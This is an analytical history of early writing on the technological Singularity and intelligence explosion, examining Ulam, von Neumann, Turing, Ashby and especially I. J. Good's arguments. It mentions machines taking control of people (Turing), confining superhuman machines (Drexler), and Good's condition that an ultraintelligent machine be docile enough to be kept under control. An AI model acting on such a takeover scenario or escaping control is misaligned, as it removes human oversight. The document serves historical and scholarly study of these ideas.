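# Early writing on the technological Singularity, from the 1950s to the 1990s

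## What did people mean by "the Singularity" before 2000?

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in history, when technology causes a change so large that nobody living before it can foresee human affairs after it. A few mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists, most of them working in Britain or the United States, developed the idea in their writings between the late 1940s and the late 1990s. Not all of them used the word, and those who did meant different things by it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium.

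In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at zero, where its value grows without limit. Physicists use the word for places where their equations break down, such as the centre of a black hole. Vinge borrowed it by analogy, and in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he explained that he meant the loss of some regularity, not necessarily anything infinite. Many readers took the word to imply infinity anyway, and in a 1998 reply to critics Vinge called this probably the greatest weakness of the name.

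### Three claims under one name

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because, as he wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, discussions of it ranged too widely to test any one point. This was partly because "Singularity" covered three separate claims: that technical change keeps accelerating, that machines that design machines will set off a runaway process, and that beyond some point nobody can predict the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Hanson's commentators, later sorted the claims in much the same way in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group he had helped found, and gave each claim a modest version and a strong one.

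The modest version of acceleration is that technical change makes further change come faster, so people who expect the future to bring only as much change as they have seen in their own lives will underestimate it. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the date when a given technology will arrive.

The idea of a runaway starts from the observation that human intelligence produces technology. If technology can in turn raise intelligence, or build more of it, each improvement can help produce the next. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, as each splitting atom does in a growing nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* others. If *k* is 0.9, a single improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.729, and the total levels off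 at ten, so a machine can improve itself without an explosion. If *k* is 1.1, the total keeps growing until some physical limit stops it.

The modest form of the unpredictability claim is that a world with minds cleverer than ours will be stranger than one with only better gadgets. The strong form is that nobody can know what a cleverer mind will do without being as clever. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argued that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who can't predict any of those moves can still be fairly sure who will win, so the example doesn't show that everything about a cleverer mind is unpredictable.

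Yudkowsky's main point was that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending the curve of computer speed past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines assumes that those machines will not change the pace of progress, which contradicts the idea of a runaway. The forecaster also assumes that a person can predict what happens after the machines arrive, which contradicts unpredictability. Such a forecaster accepts only acceleration, and Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate of that school.

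A runaway can begin without progress already accelerating. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good described an "explosion" of machine design that starts from a single machine good enough to design a better one. His reasoning would apply equally if progress until then had been slow. A runaway also doesn't have to make the future impossible to understand. In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took superintelligence seriously and still, as Vinge acknowledged, made a case that people could understand superhuman minds.

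The claim of unpredictability can also stand alone. When questioned, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any in the past. He expected the change to be very fast but treated its speed as a likely side effect. Someone who expected the transition to take a century could accept both claims. The second is much milder than his 1993 description of science-fiction writers facing an "opaque wall across the future", though he said his intuition still favoured the stronger view.

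A writer could also deny that progress was accelerating without ruling out the other ideas associated with the Singularity. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in 1969 that progress was coming to an end but, according to Vinge, allowed that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

These claims are separate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A chart of ever faster chips supports acceleration, but it does not show whether a machine can design a better machine or whether people could understand the result. Later usage is also inconsistent. Yudkowsky held that the original meaning was Vinge's, the unpredictable future, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defined a singularity only as an intelligence explosion.

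### The vocabulary

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine is by definition better at it than any person. Later writers mostly say "superintelligence" instead of using Good's term.

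Good used "intelligence explosion" for what he expected to follow when machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. "Recursive self-improvement" is a later name for the process behind it, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. The explosion is only one possible outcome of that process, as the case of *k* below one shows. Writers in the 1990s also argued about the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human to far superhuman ability. A hard takeoff is abrupt, taking days or even hours in some accounts, while a soft one leaves people time to adjust.

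These terms suggest a machine mind separate from its makers, but some writers expected a different route. Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean linking people with computers and networks until the combination could reasonably be considered superhuman. He thought this was very likely easier than creating artificial intelligence, because it starts with humans, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He judged that by 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

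Uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. It appealed to these writers because it seemed to avoid the need for a theory of intelligence. An engineer would have to copy a brain accurately, but would not necessarily have to know why it works. A copy on faster hardware would think faster, but not necessarily better. Vinge called superhumanity that consists only of speed "weak", and thought that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might still never reach a human insight.

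Uploading and amplification are both goals of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The best-organised transhumanists of the 1990s were the extropians, whose magazine, *Extropy*, began in 1988 and whose mailing list began in 1991. Hanson held the open part of his 1998 discussion on that list.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 Moore, who had by then co-founded the chip maker Intel, changed the period to two years. Writers on the Singularity used the law more loosely, to mean that the speed of computers, or the computing power that a dollar buys, doubles every eighteen months to two years and will go on doing so. The choice of period matters because, over thirty years, doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about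 33,000, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about a million.

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steadiness of this trend. The trend bears most directly on hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain. Its implications for software are much less clear, as Vinge knew. In 1998 he proposed a half-joking rival law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware's power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so a million-fold gain would bring only about twenty such improvements. Vinge offered this as the most likely reason the Singularity might never happen, without claiming it was true.

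### The texts

These ideas came from several authors. Luke Muehlhauser traced them in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) and found that they changed gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades. The main texts from 1949 to 1998 follow.

| Year | Author | Profession | Text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | John von Neumann | Mathematician | Lectures on automata, University of Illinois | Above a critical complexity, machines can build machines more complex than themselves |
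| 1951 | Alan Turing | Mathematician | *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people and take control |
| 1958 | Stanislaw Ulam | Mathematician | *Tribute to John von Neumann* | Recalls a conversation about an approaching "singularity" in history |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | Statistician | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* | A machine that designs better machines sets off an "explosion" |
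| 1965 | I. J. Good | Statistician | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Defines the ultraintelligent machine and names the intelligence explosion |
| 1969 | Gunther Stent | Molecular biologist | *The Coming of the Golden Age* | Progress is nearing its end |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz | Engineer | *The Ignorance Explosion* | People are unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent machine |
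| 1983 | Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | Column in *Omni* magazine | Minds greater than ours set a limit to extrapolation |
| 1984 | Marvin Minsky | AI researcher | Afterword to Vinge's *True Names* | Powerful machines may misread what their makers want |
| 1985 | Ray Solomonoff | Mathematician | *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* | Estimates how fast machine research would grow after human-level AI |
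| 1986 | Eric Drexler | Engineer | *Engines of Creation* | Expects superhuman machines and proposes ways to confine them |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Roboticist | *Mind Children* | Estimates when computers will match the brain |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Makes superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity |
| 1996 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught writer on AI | *Staring into the Singularity* | Computers that design computers would keep shortening the time each doubling takes |
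| 1998 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Tries to predict when superintelligence will arrive |
| 1998 | Robin Hanson | Economist | *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* | Gathers criticism of Vinge's idea, with his replies |

The idea that machines might succeed human beings is much older than any of these. On 13 June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler compared the growth of machinery to the evolution of species and concluded that people were creating their own successors, and would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. But he expected this to take ages, and he thought machines would go on depending on people to reproduce them, at least until they developed reproductive organs that he could hardly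 imagine. His machines therefore improve only as fast as people improve them. The American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell removed that limit. In his story *The Last Evolution* (1932), human beings and invaders from space wipe each other out, leaving the solar system to the machines. In *The Machine* (1935), the people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to making a better one, and it advances slowly at first, then faster and faster as it improves itself. Campbell thus described runaway self-improvement in fiction fourteen years before von Neumann lectured in Illinois on machines that build more complex machines.

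## What did von Neumann, Turing and their contemporaries say?

The word "singularity" entered this literature through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on some of the earliest electronic computers. After he died in February 1957, aged 53, the American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, to write about his life and work. The sentence that Vinge and others later quoted comes five pages into the obituary.

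### One sentence in an obituary

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

The sentence about the singularity is Ulam's own summary of what the two men discussed, since he put quotation marks around the remark just before it but not around the sentence itself. He didn't date the conversation or say which of them thought of the mathematical phrase. The sentence doesn't mention machines, and the paragraph in which the singularity first appears is about whether future people will still care about science. Von Neumann thought that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, and he worried that civilisation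 might come to value such work less. People's interests might change, he said in the quoted remark, and "the present curiosities in science may cease".

Later writers combined claims about acceleration, a runaway process and unpredictability, but Ulam's sentence clearly contains only the first. It describes no runaway process, and it implies unpredictability only through the mathematics, since Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue, not that nobody could foresee them.

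In mathematics, an essential singularity is a singularity near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The singularity of 1/x at zero is a milder kind, called a pole. The standard example of an essential singularity is e^(1/z) at zero, where z is a complex number, meaning a point on a plane rather than a line. As z approaches zero from the right, the function grows rapidly: at z = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at z = 0.01 it is a number with 44 digits. As z approaches from the left, the function shrinks towards zero. If z approaches from directly above or below, the function's value keeps a constant size and circles faster and faster. In any region around zero, however small, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, so knowing that z is close to zero gives almost no information about the function's value. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, he was describing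 a future that tends towards no definite state, which is different from growth to infinity.

A page later, Ulam used another mathematical term, writing that von Neumann's extraordinarily detailed knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". An analytic function's values on one small region determine its values everywhere the function can be extended. Analytic continuation works outwards from the known region, but it cannot pass through a singularity. On a plane it can often go around one, but this is not possible in history, which moves in only one direction.

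The two phrases could be connected. Von Neumann forecast by extending the pattern of the past, and the singularity would then be the point where that method fails. This is only an interpretation, because Ulam never made the connection, and he applied "analytic continuation" to von Neumann's forecasts of politics and war. The paragraph between the two passages gives it some support, since it describes von Neumann's habit of commenting on history and society in mathematical language. Ulam changed the wording of "analytic continuation", which was "analytic prolongation" in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957. That draft, which survives in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), already had the singularity sentence in its final wording, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article.

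Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was mixed. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. But after the war, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of history was too rational, perhaps because of game theory's influence.

### The crisis of 1955

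In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for the business magazine Fortune, von Neumann argued that the Earth was becoming too small for accelerating technology. He observed that human habits and reaction times fix how long most activities take, so faster machines and communications mainly let people do bigger things over a wider area in the same time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial societies could absorb this growth by spreading into new territory and joining into larger political units. By 1955, he said, they were running out of room. Nuclear weapons made the problem obvious, because existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. He expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that nobody could say when or how it would end.

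Von Neumann picked out four developments: cheap nuclear energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate. All four were useful but could also serve as weapons or help to make them, and most could have effects anywhere on the globe. He thought climate control could be worse than the nuclear danger. In a few paragraphs on automation, he described machines with as many as 10,000 vacuum tubes and expected them to take over much industrial control and economic planning, but he didn't suggest that they might think or design other machines.

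Von Neumann saw no point in banning dangerous technologies. He thought the sciences were too intertwined, and that only a world authority could enforce a ban. If nations could create an authority strong enough to do so, they would already have solved their problems by other means. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he saw the best hope in a long series of small, correct decisions.

Von Neumann and Ulam may well have talked about this sort of thing. The essay comes closest to Ulam's sentence near its end, where von Neumann wrote that nobody can predict how technology will transform politics and society, and that most first guesses are wrong. But the crisis he described comes from growth meeting a fixed limit, the surface of the planet, and would arise even if no machine ever became intelligent.

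Von Neumann knew how quickly computers were improving. In *Defense in Atomic War*, which he wrote while serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or a thousandfold in ten years. Moore reported about the same rate for chips in 1965. Von Neumann's example of what this growth made possible was calculating missile trajectories.

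### Machines that build more complex machines

Von Neumann presented his ideas about machines that outdo their makers in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The Illinois lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited.

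Von Neumann started from a paradox. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the equipment to carry that description out, so the builder should be more complicated than what it builds, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A line of machines building machines should therefore get simpler with each generation. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved an object's operations are, not how intricate it looks.

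To resolve the paradox, he imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of simple parts. There were about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, muscles and devices for joining and cutting. The machine consists of three devices. A constructor assembles any machine from the floating parts by following its description, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller operates the other two. The constructor corresponds to the British mathematician Alan Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine when given its description. Given the description of some machine X, the three devices work as follows.

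1. The copier turns the description into two copies.
2. The constructor builds X, using up one copy as it goes.
3. The controller attaches the remaining copy to X and releases them together.

If X is the constructor, copier and controller together, they build a duplicate of all three, attach its description, and release it to do the same. The devices can reproduce only together. Von Neumann pointed out that this isn't circular, because he had defined each device before choosing X. The constructor follows the description, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

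The three devices can also build an offspring with more working parts than its parent. If the description covers a fourth device, D, as well as the constructor, copier and controller, the original three will build all four. Von Neumann also considered random changes to the description. A change in the part that describes the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but if the change is in the part that describes D, the offspring can still reproduce and passes on the altered D, as a living thing passes on a mutation.

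Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex. In the Illinois lectures he said that this process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate.

Muehlhauser judged that von Neumann here "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The wording is close, and von Neumann did remove one objection by showing that nothing in logic prevents a machine from building something more complicated than itself. But in the 1948 lecture he said that a larger product requires a larger set of instructions, which someone must supply. In his scheme a new description comes either from an engineer or from a random change, which will most probably be fatal, and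 no machine works out how to improve a description. He also said nothing about each generation arriving sooner than the last, and complication as he defined it is not the same as intelligence.

The threshold was a conjecture. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that it would remain vague until somebody properly defined complication. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he listed five questions about automata and promised positive answers to four, including whether a machine can reproduce itself. The fifth was whether machines building machines can progress from simple types to increasingly complicated and efficient ones. He offered only a partial answer to it because the question needed to be stated more clearly, particularly what "efficient" meant. He seems to have stopped work on the manuscript in 1953, and Burks completed the design of the self-reproducing machine.

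Commentators differ about von Neumann's aim. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex machines that could solve real problems. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* presents his goal as a theory of life, and his threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. In both accounts the machines improve by evolving, as species do.

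### Turing's heretical theory

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) asked his listeners to suppose that machines more intelligent than people were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel on the same theme as his earlier newspaper letter.

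The machines Turing described improve much as scholars do, by living long and talking with each other, not by designing their successors. Improving this way could be enough for them to overtake people, but Turing didn't explain why each gain should make the next one larger or quicker, and he gave no calculation to support his claim that overtaking people would "not take long".

He was even vaguer about when it would begin. In another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting off the power at the right moments, he thought the human species would feel greatly humbled. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, dismissed these predictions in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". Turing was clearly enjoying himself, but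 he made much the same point in both talks, and his joking tone doesn't weaken the argument.

### Machines that exceed their designer

The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch took part in the discussion after von Neumann's Hixon lecture and added to its argument four years later. *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (McCulloch, 1952) described machines that learn chess without being told the rules. Their opponents stop playing whenever a machine makes an illegal move. Such a machine could learn other games in the same way, though it could never be certain of the rules. If its opponents cheated consistently, it would take the cheating for part of the game.

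McCulloch then said that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, because it could learn, could make other machines "better adapted to its environment", or change them as the environment changed. This addition is important because the improvement now comes from what the parent has learned and not from accident. If McCulloch had added that the better machines would also be better at making machines, he would have described an intelligence explosion. Instead, he suggested that human beings are the product of such a process, robots "begotten of simpler robots, back to the primordial slime".

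In a 1952 paper on chess-playing machines, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine can surpass its designer, provided that it learns from its own experience, because the environment then contributes to the design. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) proposed a general method for amplifying intelligence. Ashby wrote that intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so looking for a genius to solve society's problems is as misguided as it would have been for the Romans to seek more power by breeding stronger slaves. The real gain in physical power came from engines. A workman with a thousand horsepower multiplies the strength of his muscles ten thousand times, and the same ratio applied to intelligence would give an IQ of a million. TIME's *Science* section reported the idea, with a comparison to a bulldozer's engine.

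Ashby treated intelligence as the ability to select. He argued that producing possible answers is easy, because any random source will eventually produce all of them, and that the hard part is recognising the correct one. His example was an equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from 50, which makes about 2^73 possible strings. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read with a suitable code, produce the correct string more than a hundred thousand times a second.

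Ashby argued that a machine can select more than its designer did, because selection can take place in two stages. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to telephone Green, which is one bit of selection. His choice leads his secretary to pick Green's number from 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits. In the same way, people could specify a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and leave a machine to find an arrangement that meets those conditions. The machine would be connected to the economy and would keep disturbing it, at random if necessary, until the conditions held. Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which searched about 300,000 random settings for one that kept four needles steady at the centre.

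The two-stage argument answers the objection, but the example of the secretary makes the second stage look easier than it is. She can find the number quickly because somebody has already put the directory in alphabetical order. Without such help, a machine would need about 300 million years to try all 2^73 strings of symbols at a million a second. Ashby discussed ways of reducing such searches. In his economic example, though, every trial is a change to a real society, and the machine would stop at any arrangement that met the three conditions, even if it was unpleasant in other ways.

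Ashby also told his readers to separate the problem of designing and building a problem-solving machine, which belongs to people, from whatever problem people give the machine to solve. Under this division, the machine amplifies its designer's intelligence only once. Three years later, Good proposed giving the machine the design problem as well.

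## How did I. J. Good reach the "intelligence explosion", and does his argument go through?

Irving John Good (1916–2009), who proposed that a machine could take over the design of intelligent machines, was a statistician. He grew up in London, the son of Jewish emigrants from the Russian Empire, and took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge. In May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German ciphers, and became the main statistician in Turing's team. He later worked with Colossus, one of the first large electronic computers. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), an interview with a former pupil, he recalled discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing at Bletchley.

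However, Good told Banks that two other things had provoked him to write his 1965 paper: a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb about how neurons work together, and an early learning machine called the perceptron. In the paper, he called it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom mentioned the intelligence explosion.

### A book review and a lecture

The earliest text that Good later cited for the intelligence explosion is his 1951 review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, by the British physicist Douglas Hartree. It appeared in "Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books", a section of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Hartree had left open whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good replied that if future machines could, then presumably machines designed before 1948 could too, given a suitable program and a stock of random numbers. He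 added that a machine would probably go from a person's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could program itself, and that such a machine could become "a modern oracle".

Good's 1951 review describes a threshold but not an intelligence explosion. He didn't suggest that a machine that writes its own programs might go on to write better programs for writing programs, and he mentioned neither machines that design machines nor any acceleration of progress. When he cited the review later, he credited it with more than it contains.

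The explosion first appears seven years later, in a lecture Good gave at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June. It had asked Good to evaluate the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt intended to learn to tell shapes apart without anyone programming definitions into it. A grid of on-off sensory points connects at random to a layer of intermediate units, and these feed two or more possible responses. When the machine gives a response the experimenter likes, he strengthens the units that led to it. Good was not impressed by Rosenblatt's mathematics, since Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his own theorems. He listed Rosenblatt's first contribution as choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity.

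But Good approved of the general approach. He thought an engineer might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that random wiring could solve some design problems "by simply evading them". He also defined learning in a way that comes close to recursive self-improvement. An organisation learns, he said, if it changes its procedure in the light of experience and the changes tend to improve it. Its method for making those changes is also a procedure, which he called type II. That method can improve with experience too, as can the method for changing it, and so on. Good used this hierarchy to guess at the purpose of the layers of the cortex, but didn't mention it when he discussed the intelligence explosion a few pages later.

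Good's account of the explosion takes up one paragraph. Once engineers have built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, they can have it design a better one. At that point, Good told his audience, an "explosion" will "clearly occur", though he did not explain why this was clear. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

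### The critical size

At the end of the lecture, Good suggested that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". People would therefore have no very good machines until shortly before the explosion, and a great many extremely good ones shortly after it. He concluded that research on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

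The argument depends on the size at which a machine becomes useful being close to the size at which it can design a better machine. If engineers double the size every two years and a machine becomes useful at a tenth of the size it needs for designing machines, the transition from one to the other lasts between six and seven years. If it becomes useful at nine tenths of that size, the transition lasts about four months. Good offered no evidence about the distance between the two sizes. The closest he came was four years later, when he passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural nets with too few components might be very misleading, much as small models can mislead mechanical engineers. If small nets show little of what large ones can do, useful ability could well arrive late and suddenly.

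Another problem with his practical advice is that research on ordinary computers may bring forward both the first useful machines and the explosion. It lengthens the transition only if it brings the useful machines forward by more. Good guessed that the thinking machine would combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. If he was right, progress on the computer would also help to complete the machine that ends the transition.

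Good seems to have dropped the premise by the 1960s. In 1962 he considered machines that might stop well short of human genius and still be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information. In 1965 he expected people working very closely with computers to perform the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, and he thought their results would attract large grants for further work by about 1980. On this view, useful machines would exist for years before the explosion. Neither his 1962 essay nor his 1965 discussion of the explosion repeats the critical-size argument.

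### From a lizard to Newton

In the 1958 lecture, Good did not say how anyone would build a machine good enough to design others. He suggested a way in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay for *The Scientist Speculates*. He was the general editor of that book, an anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas.

He began with evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in the early part, and that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there the steps are:

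1. At many times the cost of the lizard machine, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby.
2. For a further small percentage of the cost, they could reach "the baby Newton and better".
3. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good wrote that at this stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed before.

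The step from baby to Newton is the best supported. Newton's brain was made of the same materials as other people's, was roughly the same size and needed about as much food, so large differences in human achievement can accompany very small physical differences. The step from lizard to baby is weaker, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to the effort an engineer will need. Good had made this point himself in the IBM lecture, calling natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind". Most of those billions of years may have gone into problems an engineer can skip, such as making cells work, and the part that is hardest to copy may have evolved in the last million years.

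Good also considered how the growth of machine intelligence might stall. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into insoluble problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can grow too large to manage. That could explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred other explanations: a larger head would make a person top-heavy, a taller body would strain the bones, and smaller neurons might be too noisy. None of these limits applies to a machine, so Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no such ceiling. If it did have one, he hoped that specially bred men and women would bring about an explosion in science and might then find a way past the machines' ceiling.

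An editorial note printed after the essay added a different objection, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The note's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection applies wherever progress depends on something other than intelligence, such as a slow experiment. Machines could then become far more intelligent without every science advancing equally fast.

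### The machine of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of two talks, in October 1962 and January 1963. Good finished a draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964. The paper is nearly sixty pages long, and the famous passage about the intelligence explosion takes up a few lines of a four-page section. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store memories and meanings, which Good hoped would help engineers build the first ultraintelligent machine.

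Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He said little to support it. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, interviewed Good's friends after Good's death. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat linked the sentence to the Cold War and to Good's years at Bletchley, where machines had helped to defeat Germany. The Cold War link has support from Good himself, but the Bletchley link is Barrat's guess.

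Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural net, because the brain does so much at once. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, or at least five trillion connections in all. A computer that sends pulses a million times faster than a neuron, but handles one connection at a time, would still fall short of the brain by a factor of about five million. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working together. He admitted this was not certain, because a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain made of unreliable ones.

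Because wiring so many units together looked difficult, Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of the connection. He also proposed a learning rule in which each artificial synapse has one of a few fixed strengths. When a synapse helps to make a neuron fire, or to stop it firing, its strength has a small chance of moving up one step. When it goes unused for a certain time, its strength has a small chance of moving down. The chances must be small, or the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

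Teachers would train this net much as they train a child, with reward and punishment, or "positive and negative reinforcement". The machine could then learn what words mean without its designers first solving all the problems of semantics. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* also contains a calculation to show why a machine needs meanings. Suppose people can express each proposition in 100 different sentences. A memory that stores sentences needs 100 entries for every proposition, and 100 × 100, or 10,000, links for every association between two propositions. A memory that stores meanings needs one entry per proposition and one link per association. The figure of 100 was a pure guess, but the saving on links is the square of whatever figure is right.

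This choice of machine affects the argument for an explosion. If people train a net without fully understanding how it works, the machine doesn't automatically understand how it works either. Its makers can teach it its own construction, as Good proposed in 1962, but that covers only its wiring and its learning rule, and its abilities lie in millions of synapse strengths that nobody chose. The machine could still build a bigger net, as its makers did, but to do better than that it would need a theory of intelligence. Its makers managed without such a theory, though the machine would by definition be better than they were at finding one.

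### The argument, step by step

The central passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* amounts to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
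5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Chalmers credited this passage with the basic argument for a singularity, and Barrat called it a simple and elegant proof, but it is not a proof as it stands. The first step is a definition and the second is hard to deny. The third needs another premise, because a machine that designs better than any person does not necessarily design anything better than itself. The natural way to fill the gap is to add that people designed the machine, so the machine, being a better designer than they are, can improve on its own design.

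But the definition compares the machine with any single person, and no single person would build it. Good expected that many people would have to discuss ambitious ideas, and others build small machines, before anyone could start designing this one. A machine could surpass any single engineer and still design less well than thousands of them working together with their laboratories and factories. Good's best answer is in the 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could communicate directly enough to act as one, while human committees rely on slow speech. If the machine's owners can afford enough copies, the machines can outdo the whole team, and the third step holds. That step therefore depends on the price of a copy as well as on the definition.

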